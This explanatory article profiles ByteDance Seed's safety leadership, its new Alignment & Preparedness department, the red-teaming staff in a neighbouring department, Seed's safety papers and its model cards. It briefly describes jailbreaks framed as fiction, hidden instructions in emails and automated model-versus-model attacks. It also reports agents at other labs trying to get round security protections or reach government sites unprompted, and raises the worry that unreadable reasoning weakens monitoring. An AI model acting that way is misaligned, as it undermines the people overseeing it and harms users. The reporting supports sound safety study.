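# Who leads safety, red-teaming and content security at ByteDance Seed

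## What is ByteDance Seed, and what does Wu Yonghui control?

Wu Yonghui heads ByteDance Seed, the research organisation that builds the AI models behind the Chinese chatbot Doubao. Yan Lin heads Seed's safety department, Alignment & Preparedness, and reports to Wu. Wang Yinglei heads AI Data & Safety, a separate ByteDance department on the same level as Seed. That department has its own safety evaluators and red-teamers, so Yan doesn't run all of the safety testing.

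### Seed and its neighbours

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, set up Seed in 2023, in the rush that followed ChatGPT. Seed now has about 1,000 people, according to *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？*, a profile of its researchers on the technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone). They work on language, images, video, speech, robotics and scientific applications. Seed has been run separately from the rest of the company since its founding, with its head reporting directly to top management and its staff holding their own class of incentive shares (邓 and 张, 2026, *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线*).

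Seed makes models, and other departments turn them into products. Flow builds the Doubao app and the image and video app Jimeng, while Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, sells to outside customers. *AI人事变阵*, a July 2026 essay on the news site TMTPost (钛媒体), dates this division to around 2024. Dola is the overseas version of the Doubao app. The models are also called Doubao, so some Chinese reports are ambiguous about whether a "head of Doubao" runs the app or a model.

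For example, Seed released Seed2.1 in June 2026, a model that can handle files, call software tools, and write and run code. Consumers got it in Doubao, programmers in the coding tool TRAE, and businesses through Volcano Engine's model platform, according to 郑's *字节Seed单设安全部门*. Doubao alone had 382 million active users that month.

Zhao Qi, not Wu, runs the Doubao app, and in July 2026 Zhao also took over the product team of Feishu, ByteDance's office software. Tan Dai, who heads ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, took charge of selling both cloud models and office software to businesses, according to 第一财经's *字节跳动，成立新的豆包产品团队* (2026). In November, the engineers who build Volcano Engine's model platform reportedly joined Seed, while the sales staff stayed at Volcano Engine. The engineers' leader, Wu Di, now reports to Xiang Liang, a senior Seed manager, and keeps a secondary reporting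 line to Tan, according to DoNews' *字节组织架构新调整*. Seed therefore controls both its models and the platform other companies use to access them.

### Four terms

The examples below are illustrations, not reported incidents.

Alignment means making a model act in line with human intentions and safety constraints. Suppose a user asks Doubao to summarise an email that contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger. An aligned model writes the summary without forwarding the files.

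Preparedness means planning for severe risks from advanced capabilities, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For example, before putting a stronger model into Doubao, ByteDance might measure how much it could help a novice make a nerve agent, and decide in advance what result would delay the release.

Red-teaming is testing a model by trying to make it behave unsafely. For example, a tester might ask Doubao for instructions it refuses to give, then ask again, presenting the request as a scene in a novel.

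Content security (内容安全) means keeping unlawful, politically forbidden or harmful material out of a service. An example is a filter that withholds Doubao's answer about a banned political subject, even if the answer is accurate. Content security can therefore conflict with alignment, since an answer may be exactly what the user wanted and still be forbidden.

The word 安全 covers both "safety" and "security". English reports on ByteDance switch between the two, sometimes for the same job.

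### From Google to ByteDance

Wu joined Google in 2008 after finishing a doctorate and stayed for nearly 17 years. He worked on search ranking, then machine translation, then large language models. His best-known publication, on which he is first author, is *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). It described how Google replaced its phrase-by-phrase translation software with a neural network that reads a whole sentence before translating it. When human raters compared the two on simple isolated sentences, the new system made about 60% fewer errors on average.

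Wu rose to Google Fellow, a rank reserved for a small number of the company's most senior engineers. In 2023 he became a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, where he worked on the Gemini models. The Information, which broke the news in English of his move to ByteDance, described him as one of the key researchers in charge of Gemini. The published accounts of his career mention no work on safety.

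ByteDance hired Wu in February 2025, and reporters disagreed about his job. TechNode, citing the Chinese outlet Jiemian, reported that Wu would head foundational research, a role close to chief scientist, and oversee infrastructure and algorithm design for large models. It said Zhu Wenjia, a former chief executive of ByteDance's news app Toutiao, still led Seed. The South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure* also called Zhu "Seed head" and said Wu would report to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, not to Zhu.

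In the rival account, which insiders gave to the Chinese outlet GenAI, Wu was replacing Zhu. Pandaily's *ByteDance Adjusts AI Department “Seed”, Yonghui Wu Becomes New Head* reported this account in English. According to the same article, ByteDance responded to a request for confirmation by saying that Wu would focus on basic research and Zhu on model applications, and that both would work within Seed and report to Liang.

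On the formal titles, the company's own reply deserves more weight than the anonymous insiders' account, but the insiders had noticed a real change in reporting lines. Several team leaders immediately began reporting to Wu instead of Zhu, according to employees with access to ByteDance's internal reporting system who spoke to the South China Morning Post. They included Li Hang, who directed the older research group AI Lab, and Xiang Liang, who had led development of the Doubao language model. Huang Wenhao, a co-founder of the start-up 01.AI, also now reported to Wu. Many of the people who built the models therefore reported to Wu from the first weeks, though he did not have Zhu's title.

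### How Wu became head of Seed

Wu's title lagged behind his role. In April 2025, *字节启动2026届Top Seed校招 计划招募约30位大模型顶尖人才* (心月, 2025) still called him the head of basic research at Seed. Over the same period, AI Lab's remaining research areas moved into Seed, including responsible AI, the field of the team that now forms part of Yan's department. Safety research therefore came under Wu as part of a broader merger.

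In October 2025, Zhu stopped reporting to Liang and began reporting to Wu, which 钛媒体 treats as the moment when Seed's number one became clear. A year later, reporters no longer hedged. 吕 (2026), in *字节跳动Seed单独设立大模型安全与对齐部门*, and 杨 (2026), in *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险*, both wrote on 13 October 2026 that Yan would report to "Seed head" Wu Yonghui. None of these accounts mentions an announcement giving Wu that title, which seems to have followed from the reporting lines.

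雷峰网, drawing largely on the business outlet LatePost, describes some of what Wu did in the position. He interviewed more than 100 core researchers individually and found strong people in groups that cooperated badly. During 2025, Seed divided its research into three layers: Edge for long-range exploration, Focus for the next generation of models, and Base for training and delivering the current one. Wu pushed teams to share data and code. Some teams that had met quarterly began reporting monthly, and a few core teams talked every two weeks.

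Even after these changes, the training of a new Doubao model became unstable in the second half of 2025 as the model grew. Several teams spent about three months reworking its architecture and data before ByteDance released Doubao 2.0 ahead of the 2026 Spring Festival.

Wu also has a say in how Seed allocates computing power. In late 2025, researcher Zeng Yan wanted to train a video model with at least 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Some colleagues preferred 100 billion because they thought the cost and risk of failure were too high. At Seed's formal review, Wu and Zhou Chang, who then led visual generation, backed the larger model.

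### The four departments of August 2026

In August 2026 Seed regrouped its foundation-model work into four departments, whose heads all report to Wu. The list of departments uses three technical terms. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Reinforcement learning, a post-training method, rewards the model for good results.

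| Department | Head | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrain Data | Li Chenggang | Supplies pre-training data for a new multimodal model and for very large models; merges teams from text, code, vision and speech |
| Horizon RL | Tang Shengyu | Uses reinforcement learning to raise the models' basic intelligence; merges staff from post-training, reasoning and visual understanding |
| Product Posttrain-Work | Qin Yujia | Builds and releases models that act as agents, mainly for business and office use, including task models for Doubao and Dola |
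| Product Posttrain-Chat | Zhu Wenjia | Builds and releases conversation models for consumers; formerly the Application team |

Reports of this reorganisation agree on the structure, but they rest on leaks, not on a chart that ByteDance published. The fullest English text is a machine translation on the trading platform Webull, which renders Li Chenggang as "Lee Sung-gang". TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026), a short item of 20 August, credits the news to the Chinese site IT Home. DoNews' *字节Seed*, an index of stories about the organisation, lists a matching headline from 19 August that cites unnamed sources. 钛媒体's *字节Seed大重组*, an October essay that draws on leaked internal emails and press reports, gives the same four departments, with the heads' names in Chinese characters.

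According to the Webull text, Seed had also appointed a separate leader for "AI security", whom it does not name, so safety already had its own lead two months before it had its own department. Post-training also matters for safety because it is the stage at which developers teach a model what to refuse and whose instructions to follow. In August, Seed divided the product side of post-training between Qin and Zhu. Seed added Yan's department as a fifth in October, with some of its staff coming from the Chat team.

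Zhu's role seems to have narrowed, from head of Seed to head of model applications and then to head of one department among several. He remains one of Seed's most visible managers. On 3 December 2026 he gave what 邓 and 张 call the first systematic public account of Seed's technical thinking by anyone in its management. Two days later, 王 (2026) described him in *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！* as a leader responsible for large-model post-training.

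Other senior people have left or stepped back. Li Hang had moved to an advisory role by June, according to AASTOCKS, which cites LatePost. Huang Wenhao, who had been running model evaluation, had left by October. 字母榜's *张楠退场，字节“换血”抗焦虑* (2026) reports that Zhou Chang left after Seed merged his multimodal work into the main language-model organisation.

### Direction from above, and what Wu has said

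Wu runs Seed within limits set by ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, and its founder, Zhang Yiming. Liang told staff shortly before Wu arrived that ByteDance had fallen short in AI. For 2025, he prioritized pushing the limits of machine intelligence over product figures such as Doubao's daily users. Zhang has been more involved in the details. From late 2023, he often met AI researchers, some of them still doctoral students, to recruit them.

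TechNode's *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance’s Seed Team Won’t Rely on AI Distillation* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Zhang told Seed it would not rely on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He accepted that this would mean giving up some short-term gains. Liang repeated the message to the whole company on 6 August, telling staff to accept being behind for a while, according to 字母榜's *字节AI数据部门“升咖”，但还是没有交给科学家* (2026). Zhang reportedly expects Seed to match the best models in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. Both men's reported remarks concern capability and method and do not mention safety.

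Coverage of Wu's appointment, the August reorganisation and Yan's department includes no public statement by Wu on safety or alignment. The October reports attribute the reasons for the new department to an internal email and to the Seed team's collective judgement. Wu's public remarks have been about people. In March 2025 he spoke of building a first-rate research team, hiring the best from around the world and finding overlooked talent inside the company.

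Zhu came closer to the subject of safety in his December talk. He predicted that the reasoning that models write out before they answer will become harder to read, because more of their thinking will happen in internal states that never become text. This is a serious concern for safety researchers, since reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to catch it planning something it should not do. But in the 25 points that 邓 and 张 list from the talk, Zhu used the prediction as an argument against distillation, because unreadable reasoning is poor material to copy.

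## Who leads alignment and red-teaming?

Yan Lin (严林) leads alignment at Seed. ByteDance has not publicly named a head of red-teaming. It advertises red-teaming jobs in Wang Yinglei's AI Data & Safety department, but Yan's department also plans to have models attack one another automatically. Yan and Wang therefore probably share the work.

### The Responsible AI team

Part of Yan's department comes from AI Lab, which ByteDance founded in 2016, according to AI在线's *Li Hang, head of ByteDance AI Lab, resigns*. One of the lab's research areas was Responsible AI, the industry's name for work on making AI fair, reliable and safe. Li Hang, the lab's director, therefore presumably oversaw the Responsible AI team until it moved into Seed and came under Wu.

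That doesn't make Li the team's leader. Reporters who covered the team's transfer to Yan in October 2026 called it "the original Responsible AI team" but didn't say when it was founded or who had run it.

A ByteDance job advertisement copied on ScoutJobs, *Research Scientist*, describes a post in "Seed Responsible AI" in San Jose, California. The researcher would study the safety and trustworthiness of foundation models and agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), and help with the company's safety and ethics products. The job was for someone who builds models rather than a content moderator or lawyer. ByteDance wanted experience in language-model research, an understanding of large-scale training and good programming skills, and would favour applicants with influential papers or prizes from programming contests.

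### An unnamed safety lead in August 2026

Seed appointed a lead for "AI security" in August 2026, but that person remains unnamed. The machine-translated item on Webull groups the job with "other cutting-edge exploration directions", so it more likely concerned how models behave than protecting ByteDance's computers.

TechNode omitted the appointment from its short report on the same reorganisation. Yan is an obvious candidate, having taken over a safety department two months later. But none of the October reports mentions Yan holding an earlier safety post, and Seed may have chosen someone else in August.

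### The Alignment & Preparedness department

On 13 October 2026, The Paper (澎湃新闻), a state-backed Chinese newspaper, reported an internal Seed email announcing a department called "Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness". Yan would head it and report to Wu. The Responsible AI team would move into it, along with some members of Zhu Wenjia's Chat team.

郑 pointed out on the financial news site Wallstreetcn that Seed has not disclosed how many people came from each team or how they divide the work. 郑 suggested that ByteDance may want to shorten the path from testing a model to retraining it and putting it into a product. Chat staff would help with that, because they already work on models that consumers use.

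The fullest account of the email's contents is the one by 杨, who lists five areas of work. The examples here are illustrations, not Seed's own:

- Model specifications are written rules for behaviour, such as a rule that an agent must ask before deleting a file.
- Safety evaluation measures whether the model follows the rules, and what dangerous things it is able to do.
- Alignment training changes the model itself so that it follows the rules more often.
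- Protective systems work around the model, for instance by blocking a command that the user never authorised.
- Risk monitoring looks for attacks and odd behaviour once people are using the model.

Yan's responsibilities therefore range from training models to monitoring them in use. They also cover the two risks Seed singled out: unsafe agents and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks*, the ultimate goal stated in the email was models that carry out tasks effectively while staying within safety and authorisation limits.

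IT Home's report on the department also mentioned two disclosures from American laboratories. On 30 September OpenAI revealed that its agents might have tried to get around security protections, and it had notified more than 100 outside organisations. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that its agents had tried, without instructions, to access US federal, state and local government websites. Neither incident appears in the published accounts of Seed's email, though 杨 also mentions cyberattacks by escaped agents as background.

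### The search for ten researchers

Seed publicly announced the new department on 14 October in a recruitment post on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service. It was seeking ten top researchers to work in Beijing, Shanghai or San Jose. The same invitation appears on ByteDance Seed's careers page, so the leaked email is not the only evidence that the department exists.

The post set out three lines of work, which 凤凰网科技's *字节Seed新部门，全球招募10位顶尖研究员攻坚AGI安全* (2026) describes. The first is to lay the groundwork with rules of behaviour, a scientific system of evaluation, and models that better notice and resist risks.

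The second is to keep improving safety through training. Seed wants to find better methods for every stage of training, including pre-training and reinforcement learning. Between those two come mid-training, which uses more selective data, and supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model examples of good answers. Many developers concentrate safety work in the later stages, after the model has learned most of what it knows. Seed also wants models to attack and defend against each other automatically. In such a set-up, one model searches for prompts that make another misbehave, and developers then train the second model on the successful attacks. This is automated red-teaming, though the Chinese report doesn't use the term.

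The third line of work concerns risks nobody has identified yet. Seed hopes to develop safety training that carries over to new situations and to improve a model's judgement. It also plans to detect unexpected behaviour, stop it and trace its cause. Training against known attacks can't guarantee any of this, because a model may learn to refuse the examples it has seen without learning what was wrong with them.

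Seed promised the team computing capacity and research resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). It also promised to seek independent testing, build test environments for agents and work with universities. The computing capacity could matter a great deal, since training experiments on large models are expensive and a safety team without chips can do little more than test finished products. Seed hasn't said how much capacity the team will get or how large the department is, so it is hard to tell whether ten more researchers would be a small or large addition.

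### What is known about Yan Lin

TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026), IT Home, 杨 and 吕 all give Yan's name and the reporting line to Wu. None of them quotes Yan or gives a previous job, degree or research field.

A "Lin Yan" co-wrote Seed papers on reinforcement learning, including *VAPO* (2025), which presents a method for training models to reason. 严林 would be written "Lin Yan" in the Western order, but several Chinese surnames are spelled "Yan" in the Latin alphabet and many given names are spelled "Lin". No published source says that the researcher and the head of the department are the same person, so the match is a guess based on the name. If it is correct, Seed has put a specialist in model training in charge of safety.

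### Wang Yinglei and the AI Data & Safety department

Far more is known about Wang Yinglei (王赢磊), also called Adam Wang, who came from TikTok. He ran its livestreaming business, once among TikTok's biggest sources of revenue. In August 2025 TikTok merged its core product team with its trust and safety product team, which works to protect users from harmful content and abuse. Wang took charge of the combined "platform responsibility" team, which added content rules, safety and compliance to his work, according to 字母榜.

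His present department began taking shape in early June 2026 and ranks beside Seed, Flow and Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. It works mainly on data. In *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data*, an English adaptation of a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, Cheng describes an organisation of around 1,000 people that sets data standards, then buys, synthesises, cleans and checks data for all of ByteDance's foundation models. ByteDance had not answered 36Kr's request for comment by publication, and insiders said the company was still settling the structure and staffing.

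ByteDance assembled the department from several existing groups, including DMC, the company's central data platform, and AIDP, a data platform inside Flow. The most important for safety was Global Data, which Fu Yue, an early TikTok employee, set up in 2023 with about 100 people. Fu's team first served TikTok and Dola, then took on buying and checking training data for Seed. Its staff already included security and compliance specialists. Fu had also worked in trust and safety at TikTok, and was about to leave ByteDance when Wang's appointment became public.

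Global Data was testing model safety before the merger. In an undated advertisement for the "Seed Global Data Team", ByteDance sought someone to lead research on safety testing. Candidates needed at least five years' experience in AI safety, trust and safety or risk work, and fluency in English and Mandarin. The person hired would design evaluations, work out whether a failure came from training, fine-tuning or the surrounding product, and pass the findings to the people who could fix it. ByteDance advertised a more junior version of the job under the name "LLM Global Data Team". Wang therefore seems to have inherited safety evaluators along with the data staff.

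A later advertisement, for a project intern, uses the new department's name and gives the clearest description of its safety work. ByteDance wrote that the team conducts "evaluations and red-teaming exercises on Seed models", covering models for text, images, audio and combinations of these. The team also does safety training to improve the models' behaviour, and revises the company's AI safety policy to keep up with new risks and with global and regional standards. The intern would help design tests, analyse safety data and automate parts of the process.

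For the internship, ByteDance looked for students of AI policy, political science, law or philosophy, and warned them that they might see hate speech, violence, and material on self-harm or child safety. In its San Jose advertisement for Responsible AI, it had asked for programmers with research experience. This difference suggests that Wang's testers concentrate on judging harmful content while Yan's researchers work on the models themselves, though the requirements for an internship and a research post would differ anyway.

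字母榜 saw a pattern in ByteDance putting Fu and then Wang in charge of AI data, since both are managers rather than model researchers. A manager may be better at running a large operation with many suppliers, and can stay neutral when several model teams want the same resources. But deciding what data a model needs is becoming part of research, and giving that job to another department slows feedback. Safety testing has the same problem, because if Wang's red-teamers find a weakness in a Seed model, someone in Seed still has to understand it and change the model.

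### Overlap, and the missing head of red-teaming

| | Alignment & Preparedness | AI Data & Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Yan Lin | Wang Yinglei |
| Position | Inside Seed; Yan reports to Wu | Outside Seed, on the same level |
| Rules | Writes model specifications and safety guidelines | Revises AI safety policy |
| Testing | Builds safety evaluations; plans automated attack and defence between models | Evaluates and red-teams Seed models in real-world scenarios |
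| Training | Develops alignment methods for every training stage | Carries out safety training and evaluates safety data |
| Severe weapons risks | Named as a priority | Absent from the job advertisements |

The departments overlap on rules, testing and training. ByteDance has not published a division of labour between them, and the intern advertisement makes the boundary less clear by describing safety work "across the Seed and AI Data & Safety departments". The advertisement is undated, so ByteDance may have written it before October and changed the arrangement since.

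In the simplest division, Yan's researchers would set the rules and develop methods, while Wang's larger organisation would run tests and supply data. That would fit Wang's role as a supplier to all the model teams, but it would not fully fit the advertisement, because Wang's team also trains models for safety and writes policy. ByteDance may accept some duplication. According to Cheng, its data teams already assign parallel groups to the same problem and compare the results. Two red-teaming groups could similarly catch each other's omissions if they share their findings.

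No one is publicly named as the leader of red-teaming for Seed's models. Wang is the most senior person known to have red-teamers in his department, but the press reports and advertisements don't call him head of red-teaming or name a team leader below him. Yan is responsible for safety evaluation inside Seed, which would normally include red-teaming, but doesn't have the title either.

### Was Seed the first in China?

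Several outlets repeated the claim that Seed was the first frontier AI laboratory in China to set up a separate safety and alignment department. IT Home put "first in China" in its headline, and Yicai Global and AsiaOne credited the claim to The Paper. These reports are not several independent confirmations. A report in the financial newspaper 证券时报, *字节跳动设立大模型安全与对齐部门 聚焦Agent安全与前沿风险*, attributes the claim to ByteDance itself.

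The company reasoned that other Chinese model teams had mostly placed safety and alignment within their companies' general compliance systems. That allows for exceptions, and none of these outlets compared Seed's organisation with a named competitor's. The claim also depends on the definitions of a frontier laboratory and a separate department, since a rival with a strong safety team inside a research division might not count. Seed itself had such a team in Responsible AI, so it may have been first only in giving the work its own department. The claim is plausible, but so far it rests on the company's own account.

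### Can Yan stop a release?

Seed's case for the department is partly commercial. It argues that safety and alignment are now core capabilities that decide whether models can be deployed at scale, as well as protection against risk. The argument has some merit, because a business that lets an agent read its files and operate its software wants to know what the agent may do, what it did and how to stop it. As 郑 noted, an agent with broad permissions can act on a mistake that a chatbot would only display. Better safety would therefore help Seed sell its models, which Yan and the product teams would also want.

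Their interests would diverge when a model is ready to launch but has a worrying test result. 郑 pointed out that Seed has not disclosed whether the department takes part in release reviews, or whether it can demand more tests or suspend a feature. A separate department gives safety a permanent head and a reporting line, but the department's effect on releases depends on its procedures, resources and powers.

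王鹏, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, took a more favourable view. He told 证券时报 that the change raised safety from a subsidiary function to a core department and would lay a foundation for agents. He may be right about safety's standing inside Seed, but that standing would matter when a launch might need to be delayed, and neither his comments nor the published accounts of the email describe a power to delay one.

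Yan reports directly to Wu, as do Qin Yujia and Zhu, whose departments release the models. Yan can therefore take an objection to Wu without going through either of them. But Wu would presumably have to settle the dispute while also answering for how quickly Seed catches up with its competitors. No published account describes a separate route for Yan to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo. It is also unclear what would happen if Wang's red-teamers wanted a delay and Seed did not.

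郑 offered Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a comparison. It defines levels of dangerous capability and requires stronger safeguards for models that reach them. Seed's equivalent would need to state which models and products Seed tests, how outside tests fit into the release process, and what happens after a bad result. China's 2026 guidance on agents calls for some related measures, including third-party evaluation, but doesn't show who at Seed makes the final decision.

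The November 2026 reorganisation made that decision more far-reaching by moving the engineers behind ByteDance's platform for outside customers into Seed. DoNews described the platform's new reporting lines but did not mention Yan or any safety check on what the platform offers. ByteDance does not appear to have publicly named any of the ten recruits or published a release policy for the new department.

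## What has Seed published and disclosed about safety?

Seed has published research on stopping chatbots from giving harmful answers, but it has disclosed much less about the safety of its own models. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) contains no safety section and no red-teaming results. The evaluation section of the *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026), on the preceding model, has no safety tests either. ByteDance's job advertisements describe staff who red-team Seed models, so the company presumably holds results it hasn't released.

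### Unlearning and second thoughts

ByteDance researchers were working to reduce harmful answers before the Responsible AI team moved into Seed. In October 2023 Yao, Xu and Liu published *Large Language Model Unlearning*, which describes a way to remove bad behaviour from a trained model without retraining it from scratch.

Unlearning reverses ordinary training, which makes example text more likely. At each step, it makes the harmful answers in its examples a little less likely. On its own, this would soon damage the model's ability to write anything, so the method also trains the model to give unrelated answers to harmful questions and penalises it for drifting from its original behaviour on normal ones. It needs only examples of what the model should not say, which are cheaper to collect than good answers. But the model may answer a harmful question with nonsense instead of a clear refusal.

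*Any-Depth Alignment*, a paper by Zhang, Estornell, Baek, Li and Xu for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, addresses a different weakness. Chat models are good at refusing in the first few words of a reply, but they tend to continue a harmful answer once they have started it. A chat model reads a conversation as one long text, with markers that show whose turn it is. During safety training, refusals come straight after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model associates that marker with deciding whether to refuse. The paper's fix is to reinsert the marker partway through an answer, which prompts the model to decide again.

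This doesn't change the model, so a company could add it to an existing product. But that also means it protects only the services that use it. Someone who downloads a model and runs it privately can leave out the extra step.

### Answer first, then check

In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe that a disguised request can look innocent until someone tries to answer it. They therefore train a model to draft an answer privately, check the draft against safety rules, and only then reply. OpenAI's earlier method, Deliberative Alignment, also teaches a model to reason about safety rules, but the reasoning comes before any attempt at an answer.

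A programmer might ask how to kill a child process, meaning a program that another program has started. This example doesn't come from the paper.

1. The model writes a short summary of the answer it would give: find the process in the system's list and end it.
2. It checks the summary against the rules on violence and other harms, and notes that the answer is about software and hurts nobody.
3. It gives the programmer the instructions. The programmer sees only this last part.

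A cruder safety filter might have refused because of the words "kill" and "child". The same procedure also exposes a harmful request hidden inside a story, because the summary leaves out the story and states what the answer would provide.

Cao and colleagues built and publicly released ReSA, a dataset of 80,426 examples for teaching the procedure. About 56% of the questions are harmless. Nearly two-thirds of all the questions, including some harmless ones, have the form of a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. Without harmless examples in this form, a model could learn to refuse anything with an unusual format.

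Most modern models refuse to write harmful answers, so the researchers drafted them with Dolphin, a model whose makers had left refusals out of its training. They used Alibaba's Qwen to answer the harmless questions and summarize all the answers, and Meta's Llama to write the safety checks. A separate classifier, Llama Guard, sorted safe answers from unsafe ones. The researchers then discarded examples that contradicted themselves, such as those where the check labeled an answer unsafe but identified no broken rule.

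None of these models is Seed's own. Founder Zhang Yiming decided in July 2026 not to rely on distillation, so Seed might have to generate new data with its own models to use the recipe in its products now.

Cao and colleagues compared their trained models with 13 other defences. They report that their approach achieved the best available trade-off between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless questions, and that the models kept their general ability in knowledge, mathematics and programming. Prompting a model to follow the steps, without training it, was not enough. Training on 500 examples worked about as well as training on the full dataset. If that holds for larger models, a lack of training data should not prevent developers from doing this kind of safety work.

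The researchers also treated self-harm separately, because a flat refusal can make things worse for someone in distress. They used 524 examples to teach the model to respond supportively, including when the user had disguised the question.

### Costs and weak points of the method

Drafting and checking take time and are unnecessary for simple requests, such as one for a recipe. Cao and colleagues therefore made an adaptive version by adding 1,000 ordinary examples with direct replies. The model learned to skip the extra steps on normal questions and answered them about as efficiently as the original model.

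Another version uses reinforcement learning. Each part of the model's output either earns a reward or earns nothing, and the researchers set how much each reward counts:

| Type of question | What earns a reward |
|---|---|
| Harmful | A safe draft, a safe final answer, and following the draft-and-check format |
| Harmless but close to the line | The same, plus answering instead of refusing |
| Ordinary | Answering instead of refusing, and skipping the draft and check |

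In the basic version, the hidden draft can itself contain harmful material, which anyone with access to the model's reasoning could read. Rewarding safe drafts addresses this problem, but it is in some tension with the original idea that an honest attempt at an answer exposes the danger. A model that has learned to write only safe drafts must already have detected the danger before the check. The researchers report that the version with this reward was substantially more robust, so the change seems to have helped in practice.

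The method also relies heavily on Llama Guard, which both filtered the training data and assigned the safety rewards. Any type of harm that Llama Guard misses could pass through both stages.

Answer-then-check relies on a written draft, which could become a problem in the longer term. If Zhu Wenjia is right that models will put less of their thinking into text, the draft may no longer show what the model is about to do.

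### Who did this research?

Xiaojun Xu co-authored all three papers. On the ReSA paper, Xu and Hang Li list ByteDance Seed as their affiliation. Li is probably Li Hang, the former director of AI Lab, with his name in Western order. Chentao Cao, the first author, did the work at Seed and also lists Hong Kong Baptist University, as does Bo Han, the corresponding author. Seed's published safety research is therefore partly a university collaboration and seems to depend on a few people.

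The paper doesn't name the Responsible AI team. In June 2026, the team's web page featured papers on agent memory, on how models retrieve knowledge, and on a tool for finding academic papers. None is mainly about preventing harm, although an agent's memory can affect its safety. The selection suggests that "Responsible AI" had become a broad research group by the time it moved into Yan Lin's department. The team may still have been working on safety, since the page featured only selected papers and some safety work never becomes a paper.

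None of the three safety papers appears among the Seed2.0 card's 143 references. Seed may still have used similar methods in training the model, but it hasn't said so.

### What the Seed2.0 card measures

The Seed2.0 card covers dozens of tests of three models, Pro, Lite and Mini, in knowledge, reasoning, programming, vision and office work. In it, ByteDance Seed acknowledges a considerable gap with Anthropic's Claude in coding and a clear gap with Google's Gemini in specialised knowledge. The card gives no comparable account of how often the models comply with dangerous requests or how often jailbreaks succeed.

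The closest thing to a safety result is a set of tests for hallucination, models' tendency to make things up. LongFact and FactScore break a long answer into separate claims and check how many are correct.

| Model | LongFact, objects | LongFact, concepts | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 High | 99.2 | 99.7 | 91.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 91.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 98.5 | 92.6 |
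| Seed2.0 Pro | 92.9 | 92.8 | 71.2 |
| Seed2.0 Lite | 92.2 | 92.4 | 62.4 |
| Seed2.0 Mini | 87.0 | 91.4 | 50.4 |

ByteDance Seed calls the models' resistance to hallucination competitive, with room for improvement. That description is too favorable for FactScore, where Pro trails its rivals by about 20 points and about half of Mini's claims fail. In one of the card's case studies, the model invented details of database entries and scientific papers while planning a simulation of how a cannabis compound binds to a receptor. Seed called this a critical weakness and advised checking such output by hand.

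The card also overstates Seed2.0 Pro's performance on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions. The text describes Pro as the leader, but the table puts it second, with 57.7 against 63.3 for GPT-5.2.

Seed measures one part of alignment, how well its models follow instructions. On 912 Chinese-language test cases with complicated instructions, Pro scored 75.26%, up from 72.89% for Seed1.8. The largest gain was in adopting a requested tone, including sarcasm. Following instructions is useful to customers, but it doesn't make a model safe, since a model that follows every instruction will also follow harmful ones.

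### Dangerous capabilities without danger tests

Some of the card's showcase examples involve abilities that a preparedness team would want to examine. In one, Seed2.0 worked out its own method for breaking a deliberately weakened cipher, recovered the secret key and decrypted 100 messages. The computation took 22.6 seconds. ByteDance Seed presents this as evidence of skill in programming and security research. A weakened cipher is much easier to break than a bank's encryption, so the example doesn't show that the model could attack real systems. But the card contains no test that would show the extent of its hacking ability or whether it would refuse to help an attacker.

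The model also designed a mouse experiment that combined gene editing with the isolation of cell components, and Seed rated the result above what it would expect from a typical PhD student. The experiment was harmless, but the claim gives Seed a reason to test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The card reports no such test. Yan's department has since named biological weapons among its priorities.

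The card covers agents in even more detail. Seed2.0 operated a computer-aided design program for 96 steps, chose the wrong tool eight times, and recovered each time. This shows it can notice mistakes that block its progress. Safety depends more on mistakes that don't block its progress, such as deleting the wrong file or obeying an instruction hidden in a web page, and the card includes no tests of those.

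These omissions matter more because of who uses the models. ByteDance Seed says its models power products with hundreds of millions of daily users. Education is among the larger business uses in mainland China, and companion chatbots are a smaller one. In Seed's own test of school teaching, Pro scored higher than the rival companies' models, but the card gives no figure for how it responds to a child in distress. Seed researchers had worked on almost the same problem in the ReSA paper, dated March 2026.

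### The Seed1.8 card

Seed1.8 was built for what its developers call real-world agency, so its evaluation focuses on searching, coding and operating computers and phones. It scored 61.9 on OSWorld, which tests desktop computer tasks, close to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 62.9. It scored 70.7 on AndroidWorld, which tests phone tasks.

Two items are indirectly related to safety. ByteDance Seed writes that Seed1.8 can judge when it needs the user's help during a task on a phone. This would be valuable when an agent is about to spend someone's money, but the evaluation doesn't score it separately. Seed also tested whether the model could follow a company's fixed procedures, such as those for handling a complaint after a sale. Seed1.8 scored 54.6, against 58.2 for Gemini 3 Pro. An agent that departs from a company's procedures might also ignore the limits the company sets, though the test measured task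 completion.

The card also has some careless errors. It gives the model's score on GAIA, a test for general assistants, as 87.4 in a table and 93.2 in the text. It also gives two different scores for a Chinese web-search test, 81.3 and 78.5. These errors don't directly concern safety, but they are a reason to want the underlying results, not just summary scores, if Seed starts publishing safety scores.

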